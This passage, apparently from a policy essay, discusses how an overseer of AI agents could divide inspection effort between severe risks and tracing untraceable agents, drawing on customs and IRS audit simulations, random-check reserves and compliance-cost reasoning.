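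The case is weaker for self-hosted agents such as OpenClaw, which many people had already installed by early 2026. More users may lead to more add-ons and guides, which would attract more users, as in the drug model. But much of the danger comes from the release of better open-weight models, and tracing operators does not prevent that. An overseer could still prepare before each release by warning likely targets or arranging for hosting companies to answer complaints.

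### What is it worth to know more?

An overseer may not know whether outside harm is 30 or 150. If it considers both equally likely, it expects a unit of effort spent on extension to prevent 1.8 of harm, slightly less than the tenth unit spent on severe risks would prevent. It therefore puts all ten units into severe risks. If it knew the true figure was 150, it would split the units evenly between severe risks and extension and prevent 2.9 more harm. Because the chance of that is one half, knowing the true figure would prevent about 1.45 more harm a year on average.

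Suppose one unit of research would settle the question. Using the tenth unit for this research would leave 1.9 more harm unprevented in the first year. If the answer stayed valid, it would make up for that loss after two years of use. If the population of agents changed rapidly, the answer would go out of date sooner, but the overseer's current beliefs would also be more likely to be wrong.

Simulations with customs records show how much can be lost when shipments go uninspected. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used import declarations from three African countries whose officers had inspected nearly every shipment. It tested what would have happened if a computer model had chosen only 10% of shipments for inspection. One version always picked the most suspicious shipments, while another used a tenth of its inspections for random checks.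 Both learned only from the shipments they inspected.

| Country | Share of the maximum revenue, no random checks | With random checks |
|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, the sources of imported goods had changed, but the model that never explored kept searching for old kinds of fraud. A more exploratory version once caught an importer who owed only $71 in extra tax on a shipment. What it learned from that case led it to later frauds by the same importer, including one in which the importer owed $2,387.

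Looking more widely also helps an authority estimate the size of the whole problem. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, ran a similar simulation with IRS records, choosing 600 audits a year. When the system always picked the returns with the highest predicted yield, it recovered $43.6 million over the period but misjudged average under-reporting by 16%. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut that error to 6%. Revenue fell to $41.3 million, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

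These results depend on being able to check any target chosen at random, as customs officers can with containers. An overseer can't draw a random sample of agents it can't find. The nearest substitute is the random sample of reported intrusions suggested earlier.

### A standing reserve for detection

An overseer could set aside one of its ten inspectors for this purpose. That inspector would spend some time on random checks of low-priority firms and the rest examining sampled intrusions for signs of an AI agent. In the first case of the invented example, the overseer would then prevent 6% less harm, a drop of 1.9.

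The reserve for random checks needs protection in the budget because its results will look poor beside those of targeted work. A manager who judged every inspector by the number of problems found would soon reassign the one doing random checks. In the IRS simulation, 53% of audits found little or nothing when the system chose every return at random, compared with 37% when it chose the most promising ones. The real IRS does about 15,000 random audits a year, but Henderson and colleagues report that the number has been falling and that there is pressure to cut it further.

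A tenth is only a starting point. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021) found in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* that each of the four countries they studied needed a different share of exploratory inspections. A small reserve also gives rough estimates. In the IRS simulation, estimates from the random audits alone had a standard deviation of 37% of the true figure. The overseer of AI agents could pool several years of results, but would then be slower to notice a change.

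### Harm that lasts, and fairness to those who comply

The marginal rule counts repairable and permanent harm equally unless the overseer gives them different weights. Suppose the severe risks are irreversible, and the overseer counts each unit of that harm as 1.5. In the third case of the example, the first three units of effort on severe risks are then worth 3.75, 3.4 and 3.04, all more than a unit of effort on extension. The overseer therefore moves three units back to severe risks, which previously received none.

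No calculation can establish that 1.5 is the right weight. But the theft of a leading model's parameters clearly deserves extra weight, because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. An overseer has reason to keep some effort on preventing such theft even when its other estimates favour extension.

Oversight also burdens the people who obey the rules. *Optimal Tax Administration* (Keen and Slemrod, 2016) argues that a tax authority should tighten enforcement only until the extra revenue equals the extra cost to the authority and to taxpayers, with the authority's cost given more weight because it is funded by taxes. Complying with the US personal income tax costs around 11% of the revenue, while running the IRS costs only about 0.6%. Keen and Slemrod conclude that the best amount of unpaid tax is not zero. By the same reasoning, an overseer should leave some AI agents ungoverned if governing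 them would cost their operators more than the harm it would prevent.

Suppose each unit of extension imposes 0.5 of costs on the operators it brings in, while work on severe risks imposes none. In the second case of the example, the gain from each unit of extension falls from 3 to 2.5, and the best split changes from five units each to seven on severe risks and three on extension. In practice, developers bear costs too, and the overseer should also subtract those.

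Even if the totals favour severity-first, the burden may fall unfairly. A provider that keeps good logs and reports its incidents is easy to inspect, so it may be inspected repeatedly while a careless operator in hiding is never inspected. The overseer could inspect companies with good records less often, as in Harrington's scheme, and pursue some serious cases involving ungovernable agents even when they take more effort than the marginal rule would allow.

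### When to change the split

The system that Mai and colleagues designed for customs uses two signals to decide how much to explore. One is whether recent inspections are finding less fraud than the longer-term average. The other is a score between 0 and 1 that measures how much incoming shipments differ from those of the previous four weeks. A higher score steers the system towards more exploration, and past results determine the exact share.

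An AI overseer could keep a similar watch on the four quantities, and decide in advance what would make it move effort.

| What the overseer observes | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Untraceable agents account for more of the harm in sampled intrusions | Move effort to extension |
| An open-weight model matches an ability that providers currently restrict | Move effort from guarding that ability to protecting targets and tracing attackers |
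| Many blocked customers switch to open-weight models after a new check | Narrow the check, or move effort to extension |
| New registrants cause much less harm than operators found through complaints | Move effort from registration to investigating complaints |
| Inspections find fewer problems while reported harm keeps rising | Enlarge the detection reserve |

Small samples can cause false alarms. Suppose 4% of intrusions normally involve an untraceable agent, and the overseer examines 200 intrusions each quarter. It should expect eight such cases, but it might find 12 by chance. If it used the allowance for chance that port inspectors use for their black list, it would act only if it found 14 or more. For a very serious harm, it might accept more false alarms and act on a lower count.

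Moving people between jobs also takes time, because someone who reviews developers' safeguards may not know how to trace a cryptocurrency payment. The overseer could move one unit at a time after an annual review. It could also train a few inspectors in both kinds of work so that they can switch at once after a theft or a major model release. Indonesia's special tax offices suggest that the overseer should also give new work time to succeed.
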